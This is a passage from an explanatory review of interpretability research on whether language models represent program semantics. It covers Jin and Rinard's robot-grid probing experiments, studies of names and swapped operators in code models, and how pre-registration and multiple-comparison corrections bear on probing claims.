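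Jin and Rinard ran the variant without this clue, replacing every result grid with an empty one. The flip gaps for the state after the last command fell from 4.5, 1.9 and 1.7 points to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The result grids may therefore explain most of the flip gap. The empty grids, which did not appear in the network's training, may also have disrupted whatever tracking it normally does. That explanation is a little weak, because the linear probe's score on the original states fell only from 64.4 to 60.5.

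### A fairer exchange of meanings

The closest thing to a replication comes from the same researchers, and it addresses both problems. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, ask what the score would have been if the network had learned from texts generated under different rules. Let acc(A, B) be a probe's accuracy when the network learned from texts that follow rules A and the probe learns and predicts states under rules B. With O for the original rules and N for the new ones, the quantity they want is

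acc(O, O) − acc(N, O)

This is how much the probe gains because the network learned from texts with the original meanings. Measuring it directly would mean training a second network. But if O and N are symmetrical, so that neither is easier to learn or to compute, then acc(N, O) equals acc(O, N), and the researcher can calculate

acc(O, O) − acc(O, N)

from the network that already exists. (Their proof needs only two inequalities, which symmetry guarantees.) They write that the baselines in their earlier study don't satisfy these conditions.

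Their new exchange makes `turnRight` mean turn left, `turnLeft` mean move and `move` mean turn right. Two commands still turn the robot and one still moves it, so in random programs every pattern of states is exactly as likely as it was under the old meanings. They also removed the other clue by replacing the result grid in each text with a copy of the starting grid. The probes then read the network's activations on random programs of 1 to 15 commands.

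| States the probe learned and predicted | One hidden layer | Gap | Two hidden layers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 6 to 10 commands | 48% | 12 | 51% | 15 |
| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 commands | 52% | 4 | 58% | 7 |

The first row covers program lengths for which the training texts included final grids, and the second covers lengths for which they did not. The gaps were also positive for linear probes, and for probes trained on one range of lengths and tested on the other. These gaps are much better evidence than the original ones, since neither unequal difficulty nor the final grids can explain them. Raw scores can mislead, since accuracy is higher in the second row but more of the accuracy in the first row is due to what the network learned.

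When Jin and Rinard exchanged only the two turns, which is the same change as the flip, the gap was around zero. They attribute this to the similarity of mirror-image states and argue that one null result doesn't count against the hypothesis. That seems right, because a probe can easily convert one set of states into the other. But then the positive flip gaps in the first study need another explanation, and the result grids are the obvious candidate.

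Even the fairer gap doesn't establish that the network tracks the robot from square to square. The activations might encode only a running total of turns, in which `turnLeft` and `turnRight` cancel out, without representing where the robot is. The original directions would then be easier for a probe to read than the new ones. Such a network would have learned something about what the commands do, but much less than a simulation of the grid. Measuring the gap separately for direction and position would help distinguish these cases, because direction depends only on how many times each turn occurs, while position also depends on the order of the commands.

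No independent group appears to have repeated either experiment.

### What a stronger probe would do

A perfect probe could run the commands whatever meanings they were assigned, so it would show no gap on any network whose activations preserve the starting grid and the commands. A gap can therefore show only that probes of limited power extract the original states more easily. The first study's results partly fit this explanation. The adversarial gap for the state after the last command was about 10 points for the two smaller probes but 3.2 points for the largest.

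The follow-up is more reassuring here. In both rows of its table, the gap is larger for the probe with two hidden layers than for the probe with one. If the probes had been learning to run the commands, the stronger probe should have narrowed the gap. A still larger probe would presumably narrow it at some point, but Jin and Rinard hold that probe size affects only the size of the gap, and that a positive gap with any probe is enough to show that the network contributed something. This is reasonable as long as the two sets of meanings are symmetrical.

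### Whether the network uses the states

The semantic intervention changes the labels used to train a probe but leaves the network unchanged, so the network generates the same program whichever meanings the researchers choose. The experiment therefore can't show that the network uses the robot's state to generate programs. Rinard told MIT News in *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* that the results are consistent with such use but that the experiments were not designed to test it.

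To test whether a network uses a representation, researchers can edit its activations, as they did with the Othello network. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) describes such a test on networks that solve a small Rubik's cube. The researchers used linear probes to overwrite one cube state with another and checked whether the network's next move was good for the new state. The edits succeeded more often in networks that had also been trained explicitly to predict cube states, which suggests that those networks relied more on their representations of the cube.

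*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes requiring both kinds of evidence: the supposed states should predict how a network moves from one state to the next on new data, and edits should have effects specific to each state. It also compares trained activations with those of an untrained transformer.

### From "meaning" to "program semantics"

The first version of the study made larger claims on narrower evidence. In *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) set out to refute two hypotheses about networks trained only to predict the next token: that they can only repeat surface correlations, and that they can't assign meaning to text. An abstract from the same year adds *Can Chatbots “Understand”?* before the original title. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics* is the version published in 2024 at ICML, a machine learning conference, and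 its abstract says that language models of code "can learn to represent the formal semantics of programs".

The experiment also changed. In the first version, programs had 1 to 8 commands, and half had only one. A linear probe predicted only the robot's direction. The network wrote correct programs 96.4% of the time, and the correlation between its share of correct programs and the probe's accuracy over training was even stronger (R² = 0.968). Jin and Rinard tried four sets of new meanings, and the probe did worse on all of them than on the original.

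The short programs make the first version's result on future states hard to interpret. When a probe had read the current direction correctly, it predicted the direction one command later 68.4% of the time and two commands later 61.0% of the time. The best possible guesses from the current direction alone would have been right 62.2% and 40.7% of the time. But the programs the network generated averaged only 1.6 commands, so the state one or two commands ahead was often the final one, which the text shows. The longer programs in the published study reduce this problem.

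The first version also argued that the network went beyond surface statistics because its programs were shorter than those in the training texts, which averaged 2.5 commands. However, the network always wrote the most likely next token, and a network that had learned only statistics could also write unusually short programs by following that rule. According to the published version, the rule does explain part of the difference.

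"Program semantics" concedes that the experiment concerns a kind of meaning the researchers could define exactly: the states a program passes through when it runs. It leaves open whether the network's states refer to anything outside the text. The network receives the robot and its grid only as tokens, so Bender and Koller could accept every measurement in the study and still deny that the network had learned meaning in their sense. But the study is evidence against their claim that a developer would have to build in the ability to interpret examples of what code does, because nobody built that ability into this network.

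The concession is only partial, because the published paper still concludes that language models of code can acquire the formal semantics of programs from predicting the next token. That sounds like a stronger claim than that a probe can read three features of a robot's state from a model's activations.

### How far a synthetic language generalises

The experiment is best understood as proof that a network can learn information about states its training texts never show. This network was modest in size and trained only on five commands and an 8 by 8 grid. A language model trained on the internet has far more to learn, and could rely on cruder regularities in any one area. Jin told MIT News that the simple language and the small network were limitations.

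The method is also hard to apply beyond code. In the same article, Ellie Pavlick praised the design because researchers can observe and manipulate the semantics of code directly, which they can't do with natural language. Jin and Rinard face this problem in their follow-up when they consider parts of speech. To build a fair baseline for "dog" as a noun, they would have to say what English texts would look like if "dog" were an adverb, and it isn't clear that this question has an answer.

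Jin (2024), in *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language*, attributes his control over the experiments to the "clean separation between syntax and semantics" in this setting. Part of that separation came from how he and Rinard encoded the commands. Each command was a single special token whose vector the network had to learn from scratch, so the name `turnRight` gave the network no information about what the command did. In ordinary code, programmers choose names to tell readers what the code does.

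## Why syntax and semantics are hard to separate in ordinary code

Code seems well suited to studying meaning because the definition of a programming language determines what every program does. A researcher can run a program and take labels from its trace, whereas labelling the meaning of an English sentence requires someone's judgement.

Unlike Jin and Rinard's random programs, code that people write for each other has a form that is a very good guide to its behaviour. A network could often use that form to predict what a program does without working through its steps.

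### How form gives behaviour away

The most obvious clue to what code does is its names. From the names alone, a reader can guess that a function named `total` that takes `prices` probably adds up prices. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes code as having two channels, the structure, which determines what runs, and the names, which convey the code's purpose to people. How much the names reveal depends on the code. The median variable name is about 8 characters long in ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes, but only about 2 in LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems.

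Even with the names deleted, programmers' habits provide another clue. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) summarise the "naturalness hypothesis" in software research as the idea that human-written code is repetitive enough for statistical models to predict. If a variable starts at 0 and a loop keeps adding to it, the variable almost certainly holds a count or a sum. A network that had learned only this pattern would label the variable correctly in most real programs.

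Some labels used to train probes are syntactic. A compiler or interpreter first converts a program's text into a syntax tree, which records which expressions belong to which statements. This parsing is enough to tell whether a function contains a loop, or whether the word "for" is a keyword or part of a comment, so a probe that predicts these properties has detected syntax. The value of a variable after the third pass through a loop is a much better label for testing semantics, because finding it generally requires following the computation.

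The last difficulty is that no general method can tell whether two programs do the same thing. This follows from Rice's theorem, which covers properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. Giving the same outputs as a particular program is one such property.

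No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. Suppose one could, and we want to know whether a program P ever stops when it runs on input x. We write a new program that ignores its own input, runs P on x, and then prints 0, and we compare it with a program that loops forever. The two are equivalent exactly when P never stops on x, so the algorithm would also decide whether any program stops on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

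The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but researchers can still prove that particular pairs are equivalent. Consistently renaming a variable, for example, doesn't change what a program does. Jin and Rinard's programs had no loops and ran on a small grid, so researchers could always compute exactly what each program did. For freer rewrites of ordinary code, researchers usually rely on tests. In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite programs. They kept only the versions that passed 100 tests and that a second language model approved, and they inspected a fifth of those by hand. Such checks catch most mistakes, but passing any finite number of tests doesn't prove that two programs agree on every input.

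### Crossing text with behaviour

In most collections of code, programs that look alike also behave alike. A researcher who wants to know which of the two a network tracks has to find or construct programs for which they come apart. This function adds up a list of prices:

```
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for i in range(0, len(prices)):
        result += prices[i]
    return result
```

Changing the 0 in `range(0, ...)` to 1 makes the loop skip the first price. With this change and a few others, we can fill a two-by-two design:

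| | Same behaviour | Different behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar text | Rename `i` to `j` | Start the loop at 1 instead of 0 |
| Different text | Rename everything and use `while` instead of `for` | A function that sorts a list of surnames |

Ordinary data mostly fall into the top left and bottom right cells, where a measure of text and a measure of behaviour give the same answer. The other two cells can distinguish them. This is the function from the bottom left:

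```
def f(a):
    b = 0
    c = 0
    while c < len(a):
        b += a[c]
        c += 1
    return b
```

A simple measure of word overlap counts the distinct names, keywords and numbers that two programs share, then divides by the number that occur in either.

| Change to the original function | Behaviour | Words in common | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rename `i` to `j` | Same | 10 of 12 | 0.83 |
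| Use `while` but keep the names | Same | 8 of 13 | 0.62 |
| Rename the function and all variables | Same | 7 of 15 | 0.47 |
| Rename everything and use `while` | Same | 4 of 17 | 0.24 |
| Start the loop at 1 | Different | 11 of 12 | 0.92 |

The altered loop shares the most words with the original, but it is the only program that behaves differently. A network that recorded only words would also place it closest to the original. If a network's activations for the original were instead closer to those for the `while` version than to those for the altered loop, word overlap couldn't explain the result.

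Failing this test would be harder to interpret. The altered function still adds up every price but one, and it returns the right total whenever the first price is 0. A network that represented behaviour well might therefore place the two functions close together. Comparing distances, as representational similarity analysis does, works better for programs that do clearly different things. For a small change, probing for something the change directly affects makes more sense, such as the output for the list 5, 2, 1, which falls from 8 to 3.

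### What probes find in ordinary code

Early studies of code models differed on how much the models had learned. Troshin and Chirkova (2022) probed them for syntactic structure, information about identifiers (the names in a program) and semantic equivalence, and reported that the models captured much of the syntax but could fail on equivalence. Ahmed and colleagues (2023) manipulated fragments of code and concluded that pre-trained models had learned something about what code computes, beyond its form. Both studies used models that are small by today's standards.

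Even on newer models, a probe with very high accuracy may be detecting syntax. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) tested 24 Python constructs that have their own keywords, such as `for` loops and `import` statements. For each, Wilam wrote prompts that used the construct and decoy prompts that placed its keyword in a comment, a string or a variable name. Linear probes on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B distinguished the two kinds of prompt with 97.6% to 99.7% accuracy at all 28 layers.

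The probe results show that the network distinguishes a `for` loop from the word "for" in a comment, which a syntax tree also does. The probes may not even have needed grammar, because quotation marks and comment signs identify many of the decoys. The high accuracy at the earliest layers, which have done little processing, fits this explanation. Wilam doesn't report a text-only baseline, which would test it.

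Wilam also reports a result that sounds more semantic. In the Qwen model, nine words from Rust's system of types and traits, including `Debug`, `Copy` and `Eq`, activated many of the same neurons, with an average overlap of 0.535, compared with 0.112 for random groups of words. Wilam describes this as a semantic dimension that the surface of the code does not show. However, Rust programmers often list several of these words side by side, so a network that had learned only which words occur together might group them too. Wilam also found the group by clustering the same data then used to test it, which makes the low p-value weaker evidence. The cluster did not appear in a DeepSeek model.

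In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) chose labels closer to behaviour, using eleven "variable roles" from research on how people understand programs. In the summing function, `i` is a stepper because it moves through predictable values, and `result` is a gatherer because it accumulates the effect of other values. A most-wanted holder keeps the best value so far, such as the lowest price. An addition sign alone doesn't distinguish a stepper from a gatherer, since both can increase on each pass.

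Vasson and colleagues trained linear probes on five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They paired each variable that had a role with one that did not, matching them on language and kind of declaration and preferring pairs with similar surface characteristics. They also ran two tests that correspond to cells of the two-by-two design. In the first, they gave the variable a neutral name, which changes the text but not the behaviour. In the second, they edited the code to remove the variable's role and measured how often the probe scored the original higher than the edited version.

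| Predictor | AUROC after renaming | Original scored above edited version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probes on activations | 0.878–0.887 | 81.3–87.7% |
| Classifier on the text of the code | 0.723 | 75.0% |
| Classifier on the variable's name | 0.492 | 50.0% |

The probes lost at most 1.7 points of AUROC from the renaming, so they depended little on the variable's own name. Their advantage on the edited programs is also good evidence, but it is smaller than it looks because a classifier that reads only characters already gets three quarters of the pairs right. For some roles, a score based on the text of the code does almost as well as the probes. For most-wanted holders, it reached an average precision (a measure of ranking) of 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the probes; chance is 0.50 here.

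The probes did much worse when they had to classify one program at a time. With a threshold that Vasson and colleagues had set beforehand, the probes still assigned the old role to 68% to 71% of the edited programs. Their scores fell after the edit, but usually not far enough to cross the threshold. One would expect this if the probes combined some information about behaviour with a lot about the surrounding text, which the edits mostly left unchanged.

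Probe accuracy also depends on where the probe reads the activations. At the variable's position in the code, probes ordered the edited pairs correctly only 50% to 59% of the time at one of the layers tested. At the end of the statement, after the network had processed the operation, they did so 79% to 92% of the time. The information the probes use therefore depends on what the code does to the variable, but it could still be information about the operation's form.

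The labels limit how much this can show. Vasson and colleagues identified roles by checking each program for certain patterns of assignments, comparisons and uses, without running it, so they might not have labeled a variable that played a role in an unusual way. Roles also aren't the same as program semantics, because finding a minimum and finding a maximum use the same role, while two equivalent programs can use variables with different roles. Altering activations to add roles often broke the resulting code, and the changes that left it working showed no clear overall advantage over random changes.

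Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, used a label that comes from running the program. They wrote matched pairs of short Python programs with random variable names and a single digit as the answer. One program in each pair used a loop, and the other "unrolled" it by writing out each pass as a separate line, so the two had different text but the same behaviour. Linear probes could first recover the answer at about the same depth in the network for both forms.

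Chen and colleagues also tested at which layer the network could use the answer. They copied its activations at the end of the prompt into a second prompt that contained the question but no code, and let the remaining layers run. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this first produced the right answer an average of 10.7 layers after the probe did, and the loop and unrolled versions diverged during this interval. A probe choosing among ten digits will sometimes be right at an early layer by luck, but the main findings also held when they required two or three correct layers in a row. The results suggest that both forms lead to an internal record of the answer, but that the form affects whether the network can use it.

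### Similarity across rewrites and languages

Code embedding models turn a program into a single list of numbers, so that search tools can find similar programs by comparing the lists. Sun and colleagues tested 14 of these models on two kinds of search: finding solutions to the same programming problem in a different language, and finding programs by the same author. A search succeeded if at least one of the first ten results was right.

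| Model | Same problem, other language | Same author |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeR | 99.6% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 32.3% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 50.0% | 94.8% |
| Llama-Embed-8B | 14.2% | 97.3% |
| Guessing (approximate) | 0.3% | 18% |

Across the 14 models, the two success rates had a correlation of −0.932. Models that grouped solutions to the same problem tended to lose information about the author's style, and vice versa. The success rates in the left-hand column are more impressive when compared with the guessing rates, which depend on the size of the collections. Even Llama-Embed-8B, near the bottom of that column, did far better than chance.

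Searching across languages removes much of the shared syntax, but not all of the shared wording. Solutions to the same problem may contain the same unusual constant or print the same messages in C++ and Python. A search based on word counts would show how much these clues help, but Sun and colleagues don't include one in their comparison.

They also measured how far each embedding moved when they rewrote a program without changing its behaviour. In all 14 models, and for small, medium and large edits, changing names and layout moved the embedding further than rewriting loops and branches did. For the largest edits, Voyage-Code-3's embeddings moved an average of 5.1 for names and layout and 2.9 for loops and branches, on a scale where 0 means no change and 100 means a cosine of zero. Adding code that had no effect moved the embeddings by 8.9.

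These small distances do not show that the embedding mostly reflects behaviour, because all the rewrites preserved behaviour and so fill only the left-hand column of the two-by-two design. Interpreting a distance of 5.1 requires knowing how far the embedding moves after an edit of the same size that changes what the program does.

Raw similarities can also mislead because even unrelated programs can have high cosines. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) found that random pairs of programs had average cosines between 0.74 and 0.98, depending on the model and layer. This happens when all the activations share a large common part. For example, the lists (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. A cosine of 0.95 between a program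 and its renamed version may therefore be no higher than the cosine between two unrelated programs.

Length also distorted the comparisons. Solutions to the same kinds of problem averaged about 280 characters in Python and 1,700 in Rust. In one model, the correlation between the length of a language's programs and their similarity to English descriptions reached an absolute value of 0.96 at some layers. Earlier work had used raw similarities to argue that Go or the C family of languages was central to how models represent code. After Diera and colleagues subtracted the common part and compared programs of similar length, no language was central in all the models.

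### Removed and misleading names

Asking models questions about code avoids having to interpret activations, because an answer can be judged wrong without knowing what the network represents. But a model may still rely on the names in the code rather than on what the code does. Le and colleagues replaced the names in programs and asked four language models to summarise them. For classes in ClassEval, GPT-4o's score fell from 87.3 to 58.7, and the other three models lost between 11 and 20 points. On LiveCodeBench, where names are already short and generic, GPT-4o lost only 3.3 points.

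In one example, GPT-4o recognised a program as a game of Minesweeper when the code had its original names. Without them, the model described the grid updates line by line and never mentioned the game. The second description is a worse summary, but it may be just as good an account of what the program computes.

Predicting a program's output is a fairer test, because the output doesn't depend on the names in the code. Le and colleagues used this test on 37 complex programs from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. When they replaced the names with simple placeholders such as `var1`, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.2% on ClassEval and from 82.9% to 75.5% on LiveCodeBench. Each score averages five runs, but the drop on ClassEval still amounts to about two programs.

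Part of the drop in scores may come from how hard the new names are to read. On LiveCodeBench, all four models did worse with names made of near-identical characters than with plainly misleading ones. Llama 4 Maverick scored 80.2% with the original names, 75.5% with misleading names and 56.4% with near-identical characters. If the drop came mainly from losing the names' meaning, misleading names should have hurt at least as much as meaningless ones. The models probably also lost track of which variable was which.

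Names may also help models recall a known answer. When Le and colleagues gave the LiveCodeBench programs new inputs, GPT-4o sometimes returned the output for the old input. It did this 13 times with the original names, 5 with look-alikes and 2 with misleading names.

Shen and colleagues separated missing names from false ones more clearly. They showed a model a function and two descriptions, one of which was correct. The other described an unrelated function. They then replaced the function's local names either with placeholders or with names from the unrelated function. These are the shares of correct choices:

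| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Names from the other function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models matched functions to their descriptions about as well without the local names, so they evidently didn't need the names. But when the names were false, these models chose the description that fitted the false names in about a quarter of cases.

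All the models in both studies are now old, especially GPT-3.5-turbo, and later models may be much harder to mislead. The studies are therefore better evidence that accuracy on ordinary code can depend on names than of how much it depends on them in current systems.

### New rules for familiar symbols

A program with meaningless variable names still contains familiar symbols such as `+` and `<`. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept programs the same but changed what the symbols mean. Their method resembles Jin and Rinard's semantic intervention, but instead of training a new probe, they gave the model the new rules and asked it to run the program.

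Thimmaiah and colleagues use programs written in a small part of the C language. Each prompt includes a formal definition of the language, which specifies how every instruction changes the program's state. In one version, `+` subtracts, `-` adds, `<` means "greater than", and several other pairs of operators also swap meanings. Another version keeps the usual operations but writes them with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which rarely appear in training data. The researchers first checked that the models could read the notation by having them match rules to plain descriptions, and most did so almost perfectly.

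They tested 11 models. These results are for five of the stronger ones on 162 short, human-written programs with random strings as variable names. The score is the share of programs for which the model gave the correct final state.

| Model | No rules given | Standard rules | Swapped operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 32B variant | 84% | 95% | 3% | 77% |
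| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

The models generally did much better with unfamiliar symbols than with familiar symbols that had new meanings. They could partly follow the supplied rules, but the usual meaning of `+` interfered. The size of the effect depends on how the rules are written. With a different formal notation, QwQ's score on the swapped operators rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%.

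Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost unaffected on these short programs, so the effect on them may have disappeared in newer models. It did much worse on programs that Thimmaiah and colleagues generated automatically, which had a median length of 794 lines, compared with 19 for the short ones. Its accuracy on the longer programs was 69% under the standard rules and 26% or 39% with swapped operators, depending on the notation. Newer models may do better on these too. Gemini failed on almost a third of the longer programs even under the standard rules, so the result probably reflects the difficulty of following long programs as well as a tendency to give operators their familiar meanings.

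The title of the study draws a sharper contrast than the results support. A model that treats `+` as addition after reading that it now means subtraction has failed to follow instructions, but it has applied the standard semantics of C. All five models in the table ran at least 84% of the short programs correctly without any rules or meaningful variable names, so their "priors" evidently include a good deal of information about what programs do. Many of them could not set this information aside, but a network could have that limitation even if it represented ordinary program semantics well.

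### Names as evidence of intent

Shen and colleagues accept that a model can reasonably use names, and object only to models giving names too much weight when they conflict with the code. They also cite research in which misleading cues gave human programmers a false first impression of a program.

Some tasks, such as finding bugs, can't be done well without the names in the code. Suppose a function called `total` loops over a list of prices but starts at index 1, so it adds up every price except the first. A reader can tell this is a mistake only because the name suggests that the function should add up all of them. A model that ignored names would describe the function's behaviour correctly but miss the bug.

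A model can also rely on names and still represent a function's behaviour. Suppose it has to choose between two descriptions of a function, and the structure of the code favours the correct one by 10 to 1. Suppose also that names in ordinary code fit the function 95% of the time, so the model treats them as evidence of 19 to 1. If placeholders replace the names, the model has only the structure to go on and is 91% confident in the correct description. If the names come from a function that fits the other description, the odds for the correct one become 10 to 19, and the model chooses the wrong description with 66% confidence. It has the same information about the structure in both cases, but in the second it wrongly gives the names as much weight as it would in ordinary code.

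The results with placeholders fit this account, but they don't establish that the structural information concerns behaviour. Shen and colleagues left the names of outside functions unchanged in their main tests because the code defining those functions was missing. These names can reveal a lot about a program's purpose, such as when it calls a function that reads a file. When the researchers also hid these names where the program used them, accuracy fell further on the related task of judging whether a function matched a description. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, for example, fell from 79.3% to 75.5%.

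In another test, where names should matter less, they chose 317 variables whose type, such as number or list, was clear from the nearby code, and changed only the variable's name. Accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and misleading names did not consistently lower it. So the models don't always follow a name when other evidence contradicts it. But a variable's type is often visible in the syntax, as when square brackets mark a list. A better test of whether a model follows what the code does would be to give a misleading name to a function that skips the first price, then ask for its output.

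## What pre-registration can and cannot fix

A researcher who gives a function a misleading name and probes for its output still has to choose a layer, a kind of probe and a way to combine activations across tokens. Pre-registration commits the researcher to these choices before they see the results.

### How 180 analyses produce nine passes

Suppose a network has 30 layers, and a researcher tries three kinds of probe and two ways of pooling (averaging the activations over all tokens, or using only the last token). That makes 30 × 3 × 2 = 180 analyses. If the activations add nothing to the baseline, but each analysis still has a 5% chance of passing, then on average 180 × 0.05 = 9 analyses will pass.

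If the analyses were independent, the probability of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸⁰, or 99.99%. In practice they are dependent, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and every probe is tested on the same items. Dependence leaves the average at nine passes but changes how they are distributed. Suppose the 180 analyses form 20 independent groups of nine, and the analyses in each group always pass or fail together. On average one group still passes, giving nine passes, but the probability of at least one pass falls to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If all 180 always passed or failed together, all of them would pass 5% of the time and otherwise none would.

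Dependence between analyses can also make a fluke look convincing. In the example with groups, nine neighbouring analyses that all pass amount to one lucky result, even though they seem to confirm each other.

Searching also inflates the best gap. In the invented example of the chest stories, the gap between the probe and word counts was 4 points, with a standard error of about 1.5. If the true gap were zero, the largest of 20 independent gaps would average about 2.8 points, and the largest of 180 about 4. A 4-point gap would be weak evidence of a real difference if it were the largest of 180.

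### Remedies that need no registration

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of analyses, so each must pass at 0.028%. This keeps the probability of any false pass at or below 5%, however the analyses depend on each other. In the chest example, the correction raises the gap the probe needs from about 2.5 points to 5.2. If many of the analyses nearly repeat each other, the correction is stricter than necessary, and the researcher will miss some real gaps.

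Nested selection avoids this problem by choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring the probe on another. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, used it to test whether a model decides to speak up in a group conversation before it writes out its reasoning. Before the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a classifier on weighted word counts. The difference is smaller than the margin of error reported for either score, so Mendi and Bent conclude there is little evidence of an early decision. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. Picking the best layer on the test data could easily have inflated the small early difference enough to look like a finding.

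Nested selection protects only against bias from the choices it includes. A researcher who looks at the final score and then tries another probe is using the held-out data to choose the probe.

A third remedy, which Gröger and colleagues used to calibrate their comparisons of models, is to build the null distribution by repeating the researcher's whole search on shuffled data. Here, the best of the 180 real scores has to beat the best of the 180 scores on shuffled labels in at least 95% of shuffles. This needs no assumption about how the scores depend on one another, because the shuffled runs use the same overlapping layers.

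As in RSA, however, a probe that only counted words would pass such a test. One solution is to shuffle labels only among stories with identical word counts. Vocabulary then predicts the shuffled labels as well as the real ones, so a probe can do better on the real labels only by using other information.

Pre-registration is most useful for a researcher's decisions, such as leaving out a strong baseline, dropping some confusing stories or calling a 2-point gap important, because a program can't rerun these decisions the way it can rerun 180 analyses.

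### From clinical trials to language research

Pre-registration comes from clinical trials. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, observed that it was spreading in medicine and psychology, but that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) rarely discussed it. They drew up questions for researchers to answer before starting different kinds of study. They also argued for registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before any results exist, as a better basis for "slow science".

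*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) discusses whether preregistration should be compulsory. It points out that some people use the term to mean a time-stamped public plan, while others mean a plan that has also passed peer review. The difference matters for claims about meaning because a time stamp can show that a researcher chose word counts as the baseline in advance, but a reviewer is needed to object if that baseline is too weak.

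### What to fix in advance

A registration for a semantic claim needs at least seven entries. Here they are for a new study of the chest stories:

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Property | Whether the chest is empty at the end, according to the list of events behind each story |
| Items | 500 new stories whose vocabulary points to the wrong answer and 500 others, with no exclusions |
| Layer rule | The layer that scores best on a separate set of 500 stories |
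| Probe | Linear, with a fixed penalty on large weights, reading the last token |
| Baselines | Word counts, two-word sequences and averaged static vectors, each with as much training data and tuning as the probe |
| Smallest gap that counts | 10 points above the best baseline on the misleading stories, with a 95% interval that excludes zero |
| Refuting result | A 95% interval that lies wholly below 10 points, provided the probe can read a control property |

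A pre-registration can give a fixed procedure for choosing a layer on separate data instead of naming the layer. The choice of baselines matters more, because registering a weak baseline does not make it stronger.

Researchers often leave out the last entry or treat it as the opposite of a pass. But a probe can fail because the network lacks the information, because the sample is too small or because the probe can't detect information that is there. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) gives an example of the third. Merin compared ten versions of an arithmetic question that differed in one digit and could read that digit from activations at the end of the question, with an average accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 in three models. An ordinary probe, which is given one question at a time, never got above 0.52, even with 45,000 training questions.

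Merin therefore allows more outcomes than pass and fail. To test whether a model uses a value, for example, Merin replaces the part of the activations that seems to hold it and compares the effect with that of replacing a random part. The result is "used" if the difference is at least 10 percentage points and its interval excludes zero, and "not used" if the upper end of the interval is below 2 points. Anything in between is "unclear", and a test that fails its positive control is "unscorable".

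### A registered probe that failed

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, asked whether a language model represents the option it is about to reject. Each item describes a maze of states with two opening moves, A and B, and the model has to name the move that leads to the better reward. A probe reads the activations just before the answer and picks, from six candidates, the second state on the path the model does not choose. Items come in pairs, with a different rejected path in each item, and the probe gets credit only if it is right on both. Independent guesses would succeed in 1 pair out of 36, or 0.028.

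Sion fitted 408 versions of the probe on development data, covering 17 layers, two probe sizes, four penalties and three random seeds. Sion then froze the best design and ran it once on a sealed set of new mazes. To pass, the probe had to beat each of four baselines by a margin whose 95% interval was above zero.

| Predictor | Share of pairs correct | 95% interval for the probe's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
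| Registered probe | 0.020 | |
| Probe on averaged input vectors | 0.000 | 0.007 to 0.038 |
| Best of three probes trained on shuffled targets | 0.020 | −0.021 to 0.020 |
| Seven text features and the model's observed choice | 0.195 | −0.220 to −0.129 |
| Probes for the other states, then elimination | 0.020 | −0.016 to 0.020 |

The probe beat only the first baseline, so the registered hypothesis failed. Out of 293 pairs, the probe got about 6 right, while the baseline that used the text and the observed choice got about 57. The probe had already scored below that baseline on the development data (0.030 against 0.156), but Sion did not change the criterion.

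The result was a clear failure, but the cause was unknown. In later exploratory work, Sion found that the same probe could not reliably identify states on the chosen path even when the prompt explicitly named them. The states had random names, and the probe represented each one by its input vectors, without context. A new probe that used representations taken from the prompt got up to 0.69 of the pairs right. But only two states lay two steps from the start, one on each path, so knowing the chosen one was enough to find the other by elimination. A control that did this scored 0.818.

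Sion then redesigned the mazes so that elimination no longer worked, and required the probe to pass positive controls first. The probe passed, scoring 0.886 on the main control, which had a threshold of 0.80. It was right about the continuation of the rejected path 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance (p = 0.18). Sion calls this result exploratory and decided against a confirmatory test, because even 600 new groups of mazes would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect that small.

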